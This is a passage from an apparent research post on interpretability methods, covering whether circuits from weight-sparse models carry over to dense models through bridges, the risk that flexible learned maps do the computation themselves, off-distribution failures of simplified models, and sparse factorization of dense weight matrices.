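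Success would still show only that the dense model uses the quote's type, not that it follows the sparse model's steps. In the sparse circuit, a "quote detector" signal determines where the attention head attends, and the head copies a separate "quote type" signal. If the dense model follows the same steps, weakening the detector through the bridge should reduce attention to the opening quote, while changing the type should not affect attention.

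*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that a node can have a different meaning in a pruned circuit than in the full sparse model, so researchers should interpret the node in the full model before carrying it over to a standard model.

Later work on bridges consists mostly of tools. The code published with that post can train bridges, which Gao and colleagues' open-source code does not include. The Hugging Face model card for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* describes a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a dense one. The sparse model has 1,024 channels, and about 1 in 64 of its weights is non-zero. The dense model has 128 channels. Neither the post nor the card reports a test of carry-over.

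### When the map does the work

A learned map between two models can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes the same problem for maps between networks and algorithms.

In one task, a network completes prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". One algorithm for this task stores a single intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name. To test whether a network stores that value, researchers translate its hidden state into new coordinates with a reversible map. They replace some coordinates with those from a prompt in which the other person is the giver, translate the result back and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm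 predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that some state at each layer leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its hidden state, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and produce a state that makes the network output that answer. Because the map itself does this computation, the score provides no evidence about the network.

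The proof shows only that such a map exists, but the researchers managed to train some using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

| Map | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | Random weights, all sizes | Perfect score |
| Non-linear, eight layers | 410M, throughout training | Near-perfect score, although the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000 |
| Linear | 410M, throughout training | Rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end |

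Non-linear maps also fitted the algorithm to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, even though those models never learned the task. Linear maps are less likely to learn the task themselves, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may still learn part of it. The scores were low when the test prompts used names that were absent from the map's training data.

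Bridges partly avoid this problem because their decoder is linear. An edit to one channel always moves the dense model's state along the same direction, so the decoder can't tailor the state to the input. But the sparse model is itself a flexible non-linear network that learned to produce states the decoder could use, so a linear decoder doesn't fully prevent the problem.

### When the fit ends with the familiar data

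Friedman and colleagues showed that simplified models can also stop matching the original on unfamiliar data. They studied models with two layers and one attention head per layer, using sequences of brackets, which came in 20 types and were nested up to ten deep. They simplified each model by reducing the second layer's queries and keys to a few dimensions.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

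A simplified model can also err by performing better than the original. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns. But it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, so the simplification had removed a flaw in the original. The same could happen with bridges, because a dense model may have interference weights, which are connections that arise as a side effect of superposition. A sparse counterpart might leave them out and so fail to explain the mistakes they cause.

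The researchers then trained four-layer models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The models' agreement with their simplified versions fell most for closing brackets and for copying names that appeared earlier. In one model, simplifying a single head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement fell less for keywords and spaces, perhaps because nearby text is enough to predict them.

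Many of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks are of the more fragile kind, including closing brackets and copying variable names. They also suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. There would be less reason to trust a narrow bridge than a broader one on behaviour outside its training data.

These findings suggest several controls for a bridge. The table applies them to the quotation experiment.

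| Control | How to apply it | Result that would weaken the case for carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Edit the dense model only along the decoder's direction for the quote channel | The edit works only with a more flexible map |
| Random network | Train new bridges to a copy of the dense model whose blocks have random weights, but keep the trained model's predictions as the target | Edits steer the random copy about as well |
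| Random direction | Add a random vector of the same length | The random vector has a similar effect |
| Held-out inputs | Use strings that contain apostrophes, strings that began far back, and code in another language | The edit works only on prompts like those in the original task |

Gao and colleagues' plots include a random perturbation for comparison. The random network is the most demanding control because it requires training another sparse model, but it also tests most directly whether the decoder is driving the output.

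### Taking the dense model's own weights apart

Researchers can avoid a second model altogether by looking for sparse structure in the weights of the dense one. Yan and colleagues approximate a dense weight matrix *W* as the product of two sparse matrices:

*W* ≈ *AB*

The input first passes through *A*, which produces a list of intermediate values, and then through *B*, which produces the output. Each intermediate value is a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. One can therefore ablate it like a neuron in a weight-sparse transformer. The method chooses *A* and *B* to minimise the average of

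‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²

over activations *h* from ordinary text, with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries.

They applied the method to single matrices in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared it with transcoders and with VPD, which learns simple components of the weights and a selector that predicts which of them matter for each input. With losses matched to within 0.001, the sparse factors typically needed fewer connections both to reproduce a behaviour and to remove it. Fitting them took less than 1% of the data that the other methods needed. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, but then had to fine-tune the non-zero entries because the small errors in each matrix add up.

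As a control, they also wrote *W* exactly as a product of two dense matrices, but this didn't give the same small circuits. The advantage therefore came from the sparse connections, and not just from the use of intermediate units.

Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the factors still don't directly show the model's mechanism. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between *A* and *B* can change every unit without changing *W*. The preference for sparsity selects one pair, much as it selects one solution when a sparse model is trained.

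Friedman and colleagues' warning also applies here. The method is most accurate along directions that are common in the sample text. If activations along one direction have an average square of 4 and those along another have 0.01, the same error in the weights is penalized 400 times as heavily along the first. The approximation is therefore likely to be worst on rare inputs. The researchers also tested a version that uses no text and treats all directions equally, but it can waste its limited connections on directions the model rarely uses.

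Sparse factors could provide an independent check on a circuit from a weight-sparse model. If the quotation circuit carries over to a dense model, an early MLP should contain a unit that distinguishes opening single quotes from double ones, and a later attention head should copy this signal. One could factor the dense model's matrices without using the sparse model, rank the units by their effect on closing quotes, and check whether the MLP unit and the attention head appear near the top.

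A match would be stronger evidence than a successful edit through a bridge, because neither model's training involved the other. But it could still result from both methods' preference for sparse connections. Factoring the matrices of an untrained transformer with the same architecture would show how easily such units appear by chance.
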